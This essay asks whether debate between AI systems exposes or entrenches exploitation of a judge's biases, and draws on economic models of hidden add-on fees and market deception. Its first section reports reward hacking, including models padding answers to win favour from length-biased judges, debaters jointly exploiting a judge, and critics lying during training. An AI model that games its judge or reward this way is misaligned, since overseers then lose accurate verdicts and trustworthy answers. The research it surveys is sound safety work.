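# Whether competition among AI systems corrects or entrenches the exploitation of a judge's biases

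## Judges, their systematic errors, and training by competition

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly by having a judge rate their answers and then making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Both make mistakes, and some of those mistakes follow a pattern that the model in training can learn and exploit. One proposed remedy is competition, in which a second AI system argues before the same judge and is rewarded for beating the first. This gives it a reason to expose the first one's tricks. Economists have studied a similar idea in markets, where a rival firm could win customers by telling them how they overpay, and have found conditions under which no firm does so.

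A preference for longer answers is one bias that training can exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to answer questions, using rewards from a second model that had learned to imitate human preferences. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (fragments of words) to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, nearly all of the improvement in reward disappeared. Nobody had intended to reward length, but the longer answer won slightly more often in the human comparisons, and the second model favored length much more strongly, so training produced longer answers. The error is easy to miss because a longer answer can be better if it contains more information.

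*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way models game their rewards. The direction and strength of the length bias vary by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five AI judges favoured padded answers, a Claude model penalised padding, and padding had little effect on GPT-4o. A judge that prefers short answers is no safer, because a model can learn to leave things out.

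A bias here is an error that goes in the same direction each time, so somebody can predict and exploit it. Judge hacking means winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) divide into three stages in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with good responses. They then show human raters two responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score, r, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability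 of one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability of nearly one. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model takes over the judging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a simple form of RLAIF in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their judge model reads a solution to a mathematics problem and votes eight separate times on whether it is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earn 0.75. The judge is frozen, meaning it isn't updated while the models it rewards are being trained.

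Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that for many tasks there is no practical alternative to an AI judge, even though it has exploitable errors. A program can test whether code runs, but it cannot easily test whether the code is maintainable or an essay is well written, and people cannot quickly read a single attempt that is millions of tokens long. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use the current generation of models to judge the next one. The judge would then be weaker than the model it judges, which would make its exploitable errors especially harmful.

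### Why training finds biases and averages out random errors

Many current training algorithms let the model write a group of answers to one question, score them all, and compare each score with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, set out a small model of what random errors do to this comparison. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of the right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects whether the judge errs. A wrong answer then earns a on average, and a right answer earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

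J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, J is 0.5. Right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones, so training still moves toward them, but with half the signal. At J = 0 the model has nothing to learn from, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when J is above zero, random errors mostly slow learning, although they also reduce final accuracy somewhat when the training budget is fixed.

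A bias breaks the assumption that nothing about an answer except its correctness affects the judge's verdict. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define a systematic error as one that depends on the question and the answer, and they deliberately add such errors to an arithmetic checker. One version accepts any answer that contains the word "python", even if the arithmetic is wrong. A wrong answer with the word therefore gets full reward instead of none, and correcting it would earn nothing more. If one answer in a group happens to contain the word, it may well score above the group's average, and training then makes similar answers more common in the next group. The judge's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate later, because training shifts the model's answers toward those the judge wrongly accepts.

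Training can reinforce the trigger only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it reliably enough for it to stand out. Wrongly accepting answers does more serious damage than wrongly rejecting them, because if the judge rejects right answers in a certain format, the model can learn to avoid that format and keep improving.

Collecting more verdicts helps only with random error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when human raters' errors are independent and centred on a stable preference, they fade as labels accumulate, while a shift that many raters share survives the averaging and enters the reward. Similarly, taking eight votes from a judge biased towards longer answers does not remove the bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats the two kinds of error separately, relying on enough sampling to overcome a human judge's noise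 but requiring a procedure that still works when the judge is systematically wrong.

Some reassuring results about imperfect judges don't cover systematic errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws new artificial noise each time the model attempts a question, and explicitly excludes persistent blind spots. Its findings therefore don't cover a judge that misreads the same sort of argument every time, even if that judge's overall error rate is low.

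Human judges make many errors that persist. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws of reasoning and moral blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes an AI system still makes after training are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They suggest adding an opponent.

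### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss. The two sides can be copies of a single model playing against itself, which keeps them equally strong. Neither has to defend an assigned position, and they may even give the same answer.

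Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without giving the judge a full list of the merits of both places. This assumes that each side has picked its best available reply at every step.

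The same trick can let a weak judge settle much harder questions than it could alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a very large number. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. In the idealised mathematics, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in the class NP if one party supplies an answer that is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

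Irving and colleagues are clear that this is an analogy. For real judges, the proposal rests on what they call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training by self-play might find it. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. The prime-counting debate works because the judge gets the final step right. A biased judge may get it wrong in a direction that a debater can predict. Irving and colleagues list belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, among their reasons to worry. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may have no reply that works. Irving and colleagues suggest several repairs, such as choosing better judges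 or taking a majority vote among several, though the vote will not help if the judges share the belief.

Later versions often give the debaters unequal roles. A proposer answers the question, and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues give the proposer a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes that accept its answer, and give the critic 1 − r. The rewards always add up to one, which makes this a constant-sum game.

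Measuring what the opponent contributes requires a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) use consultancy, in which a single expert argues before the judge for one of two answers, assigned at random. They describe it as a worst case of RLHF, in which judges who cannot tell true from false end up rewarding models for sounding truthful. The consultant is right only about half the time, and an ordinary trained model may be right far more often, so a debate that beats this kind of consultancy does not necessarily beat ordinary training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder form, open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

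### What a rival does with a bias

The hope behind debate is that a debater will point out when its opponent exploits the judge. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Gabaix and Laibson asked why hidden fees survive at banks and hotels with plenty of competitors, when a competitor could reveal the fees and win over the customers. Their answer depends on what a firm gains by revealing them. Incentives matter in the same way for debaters, which are rewarded for winning. Training will favour exposing a trick if that wins more verdicts than copying it. If copying wins more, both debaters will learn to exploit the judge.

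Competition can correct, offset or entrench a judge's bias. When two AI systems argue before the judge who likes long answers, the bias is corrected if one points out that half of the other's answer is repetition and the judge stops giving credit for it. A frozen judge carries nothing over from one debate to the next, so it has to be corrected again each time. The bias is offset if both systems pad their answers equally. The judge still likes length, but something else decides the verdict. The bias is entrenched if it keeps deciding verdicts or if exploiting it brings more reward than before. This happens when one system wins by padding better than the other, and the loser learns to pad more.

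Competitors can offset each other's use of a judge's bias only if both can exploit it equally, and unequal roles can prevent this. For example, a judge that is swayed by confident accusations favours the critic, because a proposer who speaks first has nobody to accuse.

### Accurate verdicts and accurate answers

Irving and colleagues note that once a developer has trained a model through debate, it is enough to take the opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response, and they do not mind if the critic lies during training, so long as the proposer's answers are correct. They want a model that answers correctly, whereas someone who runs debates to check the work of a finished AI system wants correct verdicts.

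The judge's accuracy and the proposer's ability to learn from its verdicts can diverge in either direction. Suppose a critic is so forceful that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the judge errs 45% of the time, only slightly better than chance. But J is still 0.1 and a right answer still earns twice the reward of a wrong one on average, so the proposer can still learn to be right, though slowly. Now suppose the judge is flawless, but the question is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong. All the verdicts are correct, but every reward is zero, so no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the judge makes no errors.

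Kenton and colleagues score the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement with the truth and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. They score the model's answers by the share that match the reference solution. They count a falling coefficient as reward hacking, so by their definition a training run can show reward hacking while the model's answers are still improving.

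## Why rival firms may leave buyers misinformed: the model of hidden add-on prices

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a firm in a competitive market should gain by exposing a rival's hidden charges. If one manufacturer sells cheap equipment and expensive spare parts, another can charge more for the equipment and less for the parts, and win buyers by telling them that its total price is lower.

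The printer market, one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, doesn't fit this argument. They note that the cartridges used over an inkjet printer's life cost about ten times as much as the printer. In a study they cite, only 3% of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Printer makers could have advertised that cost for almost nothing, but they competed on the price of the printer instead.

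### A room, a fee and two kinds of guest

Gabaix and Laibson's running example is a hotel. A room costs the hotel $100 to supply. Guests may also pay up to $20 for add-ons, which are extras bought alongside the main product or after it, such as parking and phone calls. These cost the hotel nothing. The hotel always advertises the room price, but it can either hide the add-on price ("shrouding" in their terms) or tell guests about it ("unshrouding").

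Naive guests compare hotels by room price and don't think about the add-on until they need it during their stay. Sophisticated guests expect the fee even when the hotel hides it. They can avoid it if they plan ahead, for instance by bringing their own phone or taking taxis instead of renting a car they would have to park.

Three quantities decide the outcome:

- a is the share of guests who are naive.
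- p is the highest price a hotel can charge for the add-on. Above it, guests would complain, walk out or find a last-minute alternative, or the hotel would break the law.
- e is what it costs a guest, in money or trouble, to avoid the add-on by planning ahead. It is normally less than p.

First, each hotel sets its two prices and decides whether to hide the second. Guests then choose a hotel, and those who know about the fee decide whether to spend e to avoid it. Finally, all guests who haven't done so pay for the add-on.

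The model assumes that hotels can advertise the fee at no cost, which is the assumption most favorable to honesty. When a hotel advertises the fee, some naive guests notice and from then on behave like sophisticated guests at every hotel, including those that still hide the fee. Most of what follows depends on this change in behavior. The numbers below also assume perfect competition, so hotels make no profit.

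### When hiding the fee pays

Suppose half the guests are naive (a = 0.5), the highest possible add-on price is $20, and avoiding the add-on costs $4. Every hotel hides the fee and charges the full $20. Only the naive half pay it, so it brings in an average of $10 per guest. A hotel that kept this money would lose its guests to one that used it to cut the room price. Competition therefore pushes the room price down to $90, which is $10 below cost. A naive guest pays $110 in total. A sophisticated guest pays $90 and goes to $4 of trouble to avoid the add-on, for a total of $94.

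Suppose one hotel now warns everybody about the fee and offers a room with all extras included. It can charge as little as $100 without losing money, which is $10 less than a naive guest has been paying. But a guest who has heard the warning can book a $90 room at a rival, avoid the fee and pay $94 in all, so the honest hotel loses that guest.

Other tactics do no better while the rest of the market hides the fee:

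- **Quietly cutting the add-on price** attracts nobody. Naive guests don't look at it, and sophisticated guests assume that a hidden price is $20 and have already made other plans.
- **Changing the room price** fails too. At $91 a hotel has no guests, and at $89 it has all of them and loses a dollar on each.
- **Advertising the fee while still charging $20** turns some paying guests into avoiders, so the hotel collects less than the $10 per guest it needs.
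- **Advertising a fee of $4 or less** would sell the add-on to everyone. But to attract a guest who understands the fee, the hotel would have to keep its total below $94, and each guest costs it $100.

The general condition takes one line. Write c for the cost of the room. A hotel that hides the fee sells the room at c − a·p, so a guest who has learned to avoid the fee pays c − a·p + e there. The honest hotel must charge at least c. The guest stays with the hotel that hides the fee if

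c − a·p + e < c, which is the same as a·p > e.

The cost of the room cancels out, so the comparison is between the $10 discount that naive guests pay for and the trouble of avoiding the fee, valued at $4.

Gabaix and Laibson state the same condition differently in their Proposition 1, where hiding is an equilibrium if the naive share exceeds e/p. Equilibrium means that no firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The condition holds in the example, since e/p is 0.2 and half the guests are naive. Their formula for the product's price is −a·p + μ, where μ is the firm's average profit per customer. The price comes out negative because they set the product's cost to zero. Adding back the room's $100 cost and setting μ to zero gives the $90 room price.

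The condition for hiding doesn't contain μ, so it is the same when hotels have some market power and earn a margin on every guest. It also doesn't matter how many naive guests notice the honest hotel's warning, so long as some do, because the hotel wins none of them.

### The curse of debiasing

Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". A buyer who stops making the mistake becomes less profitable, and the firm that taught the buyer can't recover the loss. In the example, a hotel that hides the fee earns $10 on a naive guest but loses $10 on that guest once the guest learns to avoid the fee. The honest hotel earns nothing in either case. The guest is $16 better off, and no firm can collect any of that $16.

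The lesson backfires because guests learn both that they are paying $110 and how to pay $94 instead. If the honest hotel could teach them only the first fact, they would choose its $100 offer.

Their second illustration is a mutual fund company that explains to its customers that picking stocks doesn't work and that they should look at fees. The customers would then buy an index fund, which earns its seller very little because competition is so strong, so the company would have made its own customers less profitable.

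Shapiro was right that hidden fees create waste, and that a firm that removed the waste could in principle share the savings with its customers. But a guest who moves to the honest hotel saves $4 of trouble and gives up a $10 discount, and the move is worthwhile only if the saving is larger. Gabaix and Laibson divide the subsidy that sophisticated buyers receive by the waste that the high fee causes them. Here the ratio is 10/4, or 2.5, and firms keep hiding fees whenever it is above 1. A similar ratio applies in a more general version of the model, where buyers can choose how much of the add-on to buy. Gabaix and Laibson suggest testing the theory by calculating the ratio for different markets and checking whether firms hide more where it is high.

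Earlier economic models also explained high add-on prices, but they mostly relied on information being expensive to spread. Buyers in those models are rational, and firms disclose their add-on prices once advertising is cheap enough. In this model, firms still hide these prices even when advertising is free, and a fixed cost of advertising only makes hiding them easier to sustain.

Hotels that hide the fee lose $10 on each sophisticated guest. They can't screen these guests out, because both kinds of guest look the same when they book, and a higher room price would drive away the naive guests too.

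When every hotel hides the fee and advertises $90, the naive guests' error gives none of them an advantage over the others. But if an honest hotel advertises $100, the error leads every naive guest to book a $90 hotel instead, and the honest hotel wins no business by correcting it.

### Who pays for whom

Compared with a world in which everyone pays $100, each naive guest in the example loses $10 and each sophisticated guest gains $6. The $4 difference is the effort the sophisticated guest spends avoiding the fee. This effort is wasted because the add-on costs the hotel nothing to supply, so avoiding it saves no resources. The waste averages (1 − a)·e, or $2, per guest. In Proposition 2, Gabaix and Laibson derive the same formula and the gap in payoff between the two kinds of buyer, p − e, which is $16 here. They expect that the transfer between buyers will usually be larger than the waste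 in practice.

Hiding the fee doesn't raise the hotels' profits. They earn zero profit whether or not they hide it, or the same margin μ if they have market power. They keep hiding it anyway, without any agreement between them.

Competition still helps naive guests a good deal. *Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver, 2024), a set of lecture notes on the model, starts with a single hotel whose guests are all naive and value a stay at $120, wrongly assuming that the extras are free. The hotel charges $120 for the room and another $20 for the extras, so guests end up $20 worse off than if they had stayed at home. When a second hotel opens, the room price falls to $80 and the total to $100, which leaves the same guests $20 better off even though they still don't understand the fee.

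In the simplest case, competition forces firms to give back everything they earn from a hidden fee by lowering the visible price. Naive buyers then pay what they would have paid if they had understood the offer. Economists call this the safety-in-markets result. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018), a review of research on how firms respond to buyers' mistakes, uses it as a benchmark.

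This result no longer holds when some guests are sophisticated, because they take the discount without paying the fee, and naive guests' fees help fund it. In this model, sophisticated guests therefore raise what naive guests pay instead of protecting them. Each naive guest pays $100 if all the other guests are naive, and $110 if half of them are sophisticated.

Educating some of the naive guests can therefore make matters worse. Suppose a consumer group reduces the naive share from 50% to 30%. Hotels now collect only $6 per guest from the fee, so the room price rises to $94. The guests who learned are better off, but those who didn't now pay $114 instead of $110. More people make the effort to avoid the fee, so the waste rises from $2 to $2.80 per guest. Sarver notes that the waste keeps growing until the naive share falls to the threshold, here 20%, at which hotels stop hiding the fee.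 Sarver also cites a survey by Kőszegi on why buyers may not object, which is that nobody believes they are naive, so everybody thinks they gain from the arrangement.

The prediction that the remaining naive buyers will pay more failed in one recent test. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played both the renters and the sellers. Half of the renters received an AI assistant that could cancel an add-on the seller had preselected. Based on the renters' measured behaviour, those without an assistant were forecast to pay $3.60 more a day. In the simulation they paid $0.38 more, too little to distinguish from zero. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 but also cut their fees.

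In the hotel model, a hotel that hides its fee has no reason to lower it, because no guest chooses a hotel by the size of its fee. The simulated renters read the terms on more than 80% of days but often failed to act on them, so they were not naive in Gabaix and Laibson's sense. The simulation is therefore a weak test of their model, though it does show that the cross-subsidy prediction depends on what kind of mistake buyers make.

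### When honesty wins

Each row of the table is for the case where every hotel hides its fee, a room costs $100, and the highest add-on price is $20. An "informed" guest knows about the fee and responds in the cheapest way.

| Naive share (a) | Cost of avoiding (e) | Room price | Naive guest pays | Informed guest pays | Can an honest hotel at $100 win guests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | $80 | $100 | $84 | No |
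| 50% | $4 | $90 | $110 | $94 | No |
| 30% | $4 | $94 | $114 | $98 | No |
| 10% | $4 | $98 | $118 | $102 | Yes |
| 50% | $12 | $90 | $110 | $102 | Yes |
| 50% | $25 | $80 | $100 | $100 | No, it only ties |

When few guests are naive, hotels collect little fee income, so the discount on the room is small. If 10% of guests are naive, the room costs $98 and an informed guest pays $102 in all. A rival can advertise the fee, charge $97 for the room and $4 for the add-on, and take the whole market. Informed guests switch because they pay $101 in all instead of $102, and guests who missed the warning switch because the room is $97 instead of $98. The rival earns $1 on each guest. Other hotels then copy it, and the total falls to $100.

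In the honest outcome, the room costs $96 and the add-on $4, and no guest bothers to avoid the add-on. It still sells for more than it costs to supply. As long as some guests overlook the warning and look only at the room price, a hotel gains by moving part of its price from the room to the add-on. The hotel stops raising the add-on price at e, because informed guests would start avoiding the add-on if it cost more.

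The other way to make hotels honest is to make the fee more expensive to avoid. If planning ahead costs $12 instead of $4, an informed guest pays $102 at a hotel that hides the fee and is better off at the honest one. A hotel that tells guests about the fee then attracts them, because they can no longer exploit the other hotels cheaply.

This stops working when avoiding the add-on costs more than the add-on itself, as in the last row, because nobody then avoids it. Every guest pays the $20, the room falls to $80 and everyone's total is $100. The honest hotel can at best match that total, and it loses any guest who misses its warning and sees only a rival's $80 room price. Gabaix and Laibson mention in a footnote that hiding is then the only equilibrium, provided some buyers are naive and some of those would miss a warning. The honest hotel therefore wins when e is between a·p and p, which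 is $10 to $20 in the example.

Hiding the add-on price in the last row is fairly harmless, because nobody subsidises anybody else or wastes effort. It can still lead people to buy things they would be better off without. A guest who values the stay at $95 will book an $80 room and then pay $100 in total. This gives firms a further reason to hide the price, since such buyers would not buy at all if they knew the full price.

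If the add-on costs something to supply, hiding its price can survive with a smaller share of naive buyers. In Sarver's general formula, hiding survives if the naive share exceeds (e − k)/(p − k), where k is the cost of supplying the add-on. With k at $2, the threshold in the main example drops from 20% to about 11%. A guest who avoids the add-on now saves the hotel $2, so less of the guest's effort is wasted and an honest rival has less waste to eliminate.

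Buyers' experience can also stop firms from hiding fees. Gabaix and Laibson consider buyers who face the same fee repeatedly, as bank customers do, and learn to avoid it after paying it a few times. In an example with the same $100 cost, $20 fee and $4 of trouble, the fee now comes up ten times. If the naive half pay it five times before they learn, the firm collects an average of $50 per customer in fees and sells the product at $50. Someone who knows about the fee from the start spends $40 avoiding it, for a total of $90, so an honest rival charging $100 still can't win that buyer. If naive buyers learn after three payments, the firm sells the product at $70 and the informed buyer's total rises to $110, so the honest rival wins that buyer.

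Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade away as buyers learn about it. But hidden fees in general may persist, because new buyers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees.

In the model so far, the size of the fee doesn't affect how many buyers learn. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, let buyers pay to become sophisticated. They find that competition can then deepen exploitation, because a firm that exploits buyers less loses its naive customers to a rival.

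### Markets that could go either way

For some numbers, hiding the fee and disclosing it are both stable outcomes. In the main example, with half the guests naive and an avoidance cost of $4, no hotel gains by being the first to disclose. But suppose all the hotels already disclose, and their warnings reach 80% of the naive guests, leaving 10% of all guests unaware of the fee. No hotel would then gain by going back to charging $20 for the add-on, because it would collect that from only 10% of its guests and earn an average of $2 per guest, whereas an open fee of $4 earns $4 per guest.

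Such a market can get stuck with hidden fees even though each hotel would stay honest if all the others did. Whether hotels would stay honest depends on how well the warnings work. If the warnings reach only 40% of naive guests, 30% of all guests remain unaware, a $20 fee brings in an average of $6 per guest, and hotels go back to the high fee.

Normann and Wenzel's *Shrouding add-on information* (2019) tested markets of this kind in the laboratory, with participants acting as sellers. Sellers often hid the add-on in markets of two, but not in markets of four, although both outcomes were equilibria. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the condition for hiding does not depend on the number of firms when advertising is free. The experiment suggests that the number can still influence which of two possible outcomes a market reaches. One possible reason is that several firms teach buyers better than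 one does. In Wenzel's *Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information*, the effect of disclosure depends on how many firms disclose, and hiding becomes less common as the number of competitors grows.

### If every buyer were rational

Hiding prices fails when no buyers are naive, a result that Gabaix and Laibson trace to work by Boyan Jovanovic and Paul Milgrom in the early 1980s. Rational buyers infer that a hidden price must be high, so a firm whose price is lower than they fear gains by publishing it. Buyers then expect even higher prices from the firms that haven't published, which gives the next-cheapest firm a reason to publish too. If disclosure is free, this continues until every firm has disclosed. Economists have applied similar reasoning to interested parties who choose which evidence to show a judge.

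In the hotel example, suppose that all guests are sophisticated and one hotel hides its fee. The guests assume the fee is $20 and spend $4 to avoid it. The hotel earns nothing from the add-on, so it has to charge $100 for the room, and a stay there costs guests $104. A hotel that openly charges $96 for the room and $4 for the add-on offers the same stay for $100, so the first hotel loses all its guests.

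In a mixed market, the sophisticated guests also assume that a hidden fee is $20. But the naive guests' fees pay for a discount on the room, so the sophisticated guests book it anyway and avoid the fee. The hotel no longer loses their business by hiding the fee.

The model's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that naive buyers infer nothing from what they see. A real guest might wonder how a hotel can afford to sell a $100 room for $90. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that every existing model of consumer mistakes makes this assumption and that there is little evidence for it, although they find it plausible as a starting point.

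They also know of no research on whether one firm's explanation is enough to teach buyers about the whole market, or whether a single firm that confuses buyers can undo its effect. Gabaix and Laibson raise the related possibility that buyers might apply a warning only to the firm that issued it. A hotel that mentioned add-on fees would then draw attention to its own fees but not to its rivals', which would give it even less reason to mention them.

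## What lets exploitation outlast competition, and what ends it

The hotels in Gabaix and Laibson's model hide their fees but make no extra profit from them, because competition forces them to lower room prices by as much as the fees bring in. In some markets, firms can't cut the advertised price that far, so they keep part of the hidden charge as profit. A firm that tells buyers about the charge puts that profit at risk.

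### A floor under the advertised price

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets where the advertised price has a floor. A credit-card issuer that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never used the card, so issuers behave as if the lowest possible price were zero. The floor for American mutual funds comes from a 1940 law, which the economists read as forbidding funds to pay new investors for joining. Hotels rarely reach the floor, because a room costs more to supply than the extras bring in.

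Buyers in this model also can't avoid the hidden charge by planning ahead. Once they know about it, they can only pay it or do without the product.

Suppose a card costs its issuer $20 per customer, is worth $30 to the customer, and carries hidden charges of up to $50. If the advertised price had no floor, competition would push it down to minus $30, and customers would pay $20 in total. With a floor of zero, customers pay $50 for a card worth $30 to them, and the issuer makes $30 on each one.

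An issuer could win the whole market by revealing the charges and cutting its total price, but customers who understand the price won't pay more than $30, so it would make at most $10 on each. If two issuers share the market equally, hiding the charges earns each an average of $15 per customer in the market, so neither reveals them. With four issuers, hiding the charges earns each only $7.50, so one of them can do better by revealing them. Competition then lowers the total price to $20 and eliminates profits.

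In general, write s for a firm's market share, f for the floor, p for the highest hidden charge, c for the cost of the product and v for its value to the buyer, over and above the buyer's best alternative. Hiding survives if every firm satisfies

s(f + p − c) ≥ v − c.

The left side is what a firm earns by staying silent, and the right side is the most it could earn by being honest. An honest outcome is also possible, but when hiding is profitable for every firm, even a tiny cost of informing buyers rules out the honest outcome.

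As more firms enter, each firm's share shrinks, which eventually ends the deception if the product is worth more than it costs to provide. If the card is worth only $15 to customers but costs $20 to provide, an honest issuer would lose $5 on each card, however many competitors it had. Entry therefore doesn't end deception in products that are worth less than they cost.

Sophisticated buyers help only in the first case, when the card is worth more than it costs. They refuse to pay $50 for a $30 card, which reduces the profit from hiding, and in the two-issuer market hiding ends once they make up more than a third of buyers. When the card is worth less than it costs, they never buy it, so their number makes no difference.

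Introducing a better product can help hidden charges survive competition. Suppose the market gains a debit card that is also worth $30, costs $10 to supply and sells openly at that price. Sophisticated buyers take it, while naive buyers choose the credit card because it looks free. An issuer that revealed the credit card's charges would send its customers to the debit card, on which nobody makes a profit. Hiding the charges therefore survives even with forty issuers, whereas four were enough to end it before the debit card existed.

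A firm that sells mostly the better product doesn't gain by teaching buyers either, unless it can supply that product more cheaply than its rivals. It will teach them if its margin on that product exceeds its share of the hidden profit. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of Vanguard, a company known for cheap funds that track the market. Vanguard has explained the advantages of such funds for decades, but its margins are low, and in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion.

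They also reason in the other direction. If actively managed funds were worth their fees, some small fund would have explained the fees and undercut the others. None has, so they infer that active funds are the inferior product. The inference is bold because it relies on the model's assumption that one firm can teach every buyer for free. If teaching is expensive, a good fund might stay silent too.

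### Inventing charges that rivals can copy

A firm normally has little reason to pay for an invention that its rivals can copy immediately. *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) examines when this is true of new hidden charges, using a model in which only one firm can innovate.

Without a price floor, a firm profits from inventing a way to collect more in hidden charges only if its rivals can't copy it. If the firm can collect $70 per buyer in hidden charges and its rivals $60, it can undercut their advertised price and make $10 per buyer. If the rivals can also collect $70, it makes nothing. This fits the behavior of printer makers, which used patents and constant design changes to keep other firms' cartridges out of their machines.

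With a price floor, the inventor of a new hidden charge gains even if everyone copies it, because nobody can pass the extra money on to buyers. Suppose that in the market with four card issuers, where hiding had collapsed, one issuer invents another $20 charge and lets the others use it. Each can then make $50 per customer, or $12.50 on a quarter of the market. That is more than the $10 from honesty, so all four hide their charges again, and the inventor earns $12.50 instead of nothing. It would benefit from teaching its rivals the new charge, since a rival that is bad at exploiting customers is the most likely to inform them.

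Genuine improvements have the opposite effect. Suppose both issuers in the two-issuer market can copy an improvement that raises the card's value from $30 to $40. An issuer that revealed the charges would then earn $20 instead of $10. That is more than the $15 it earns by hiding them, so one issuer would reveal them and both would lose their profits. An issuer would therefore pay to prevent such an improvement.

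Heidhues and colleagues point out that card issuers have quickly copied one another's teaser rates and fees, and that many share data through a service that shows them what the others do. Hotels could invent surprising charges for cancellations and changes, but seem less interested in doing so. This contrast fits the model, though the researchers accept that it could have other causes.

### Buyers who check one thing

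In the models so far, buyers overlook a charge entirely. Spiegler (2005), in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, models a different weakness. A bank offers many services, and a new customer doesn't know which ones will matter. The customer picks one at random, compares the banks on that service alone and joins the one with the best terms. The customer later uses many services and pays whatever the bank charges for them.

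In Spiegler's model, each service creates a gain of $1, which the bank and the customer divide. If a bank had to divide the gain in the same way for every service, customers would always choose correctly and competition would give them the full dollar. But the banks can vary the split from one service to another, and they do. With two banks, the customer's share is spread evenly between nothing and $1. With six, each bank gives customers the full dollar on about 49% of its services and at most about 10 cents on each of the rest. The customer's average share is 50 cents however many banks there are.

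A bank's service attracts customers who happened to check its price, and earns money from customers who checked the price of a different service. When there are many rivals, one of them is probably giving the service away, so a moderate price attracts hardly anyone and also earns less than a high price. Banks therefore drop moderate prices, using giveaways to attract customers and high prices to make money from them. An observer who looked only at the giveaways would think competition was getting fiercer.

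More competition can also leave customers worse off. When banks choose quality as well as price, and there are enough of them, they overspend on the quality of the showcase services, and customers bear the whole loss. A good alternative doesn't protect customers either. Suppose they already have an option that they know is worth 70 cents. With five banks in the market, 97% of customers leave that option for a bank that gives them 50 cents on average, because at least one bank looked perfect on the service they checked.

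Checking more services helps customers. Spiegler derives a minimum for the share of the gain that banks keep, which falls from 25% when customers check one service to about 3.5% when they check ten. The actual share may be much higher than the minimum, as it is when customers check one service and banks keep 50%. If a customer will use only one service and knows which, checking that service is enough and ordinary price competition returns.

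The number of competitors has yet another effect in *The market for quacks* (2006), Spiegler's model of patients who choose healers by anecdote. The treatments do nothing, so rational patients would buy none. Patients who rely on anecdotes do buy, and their loss can grow as the first few quacks enter, then shrink as many more enter and lower the price.

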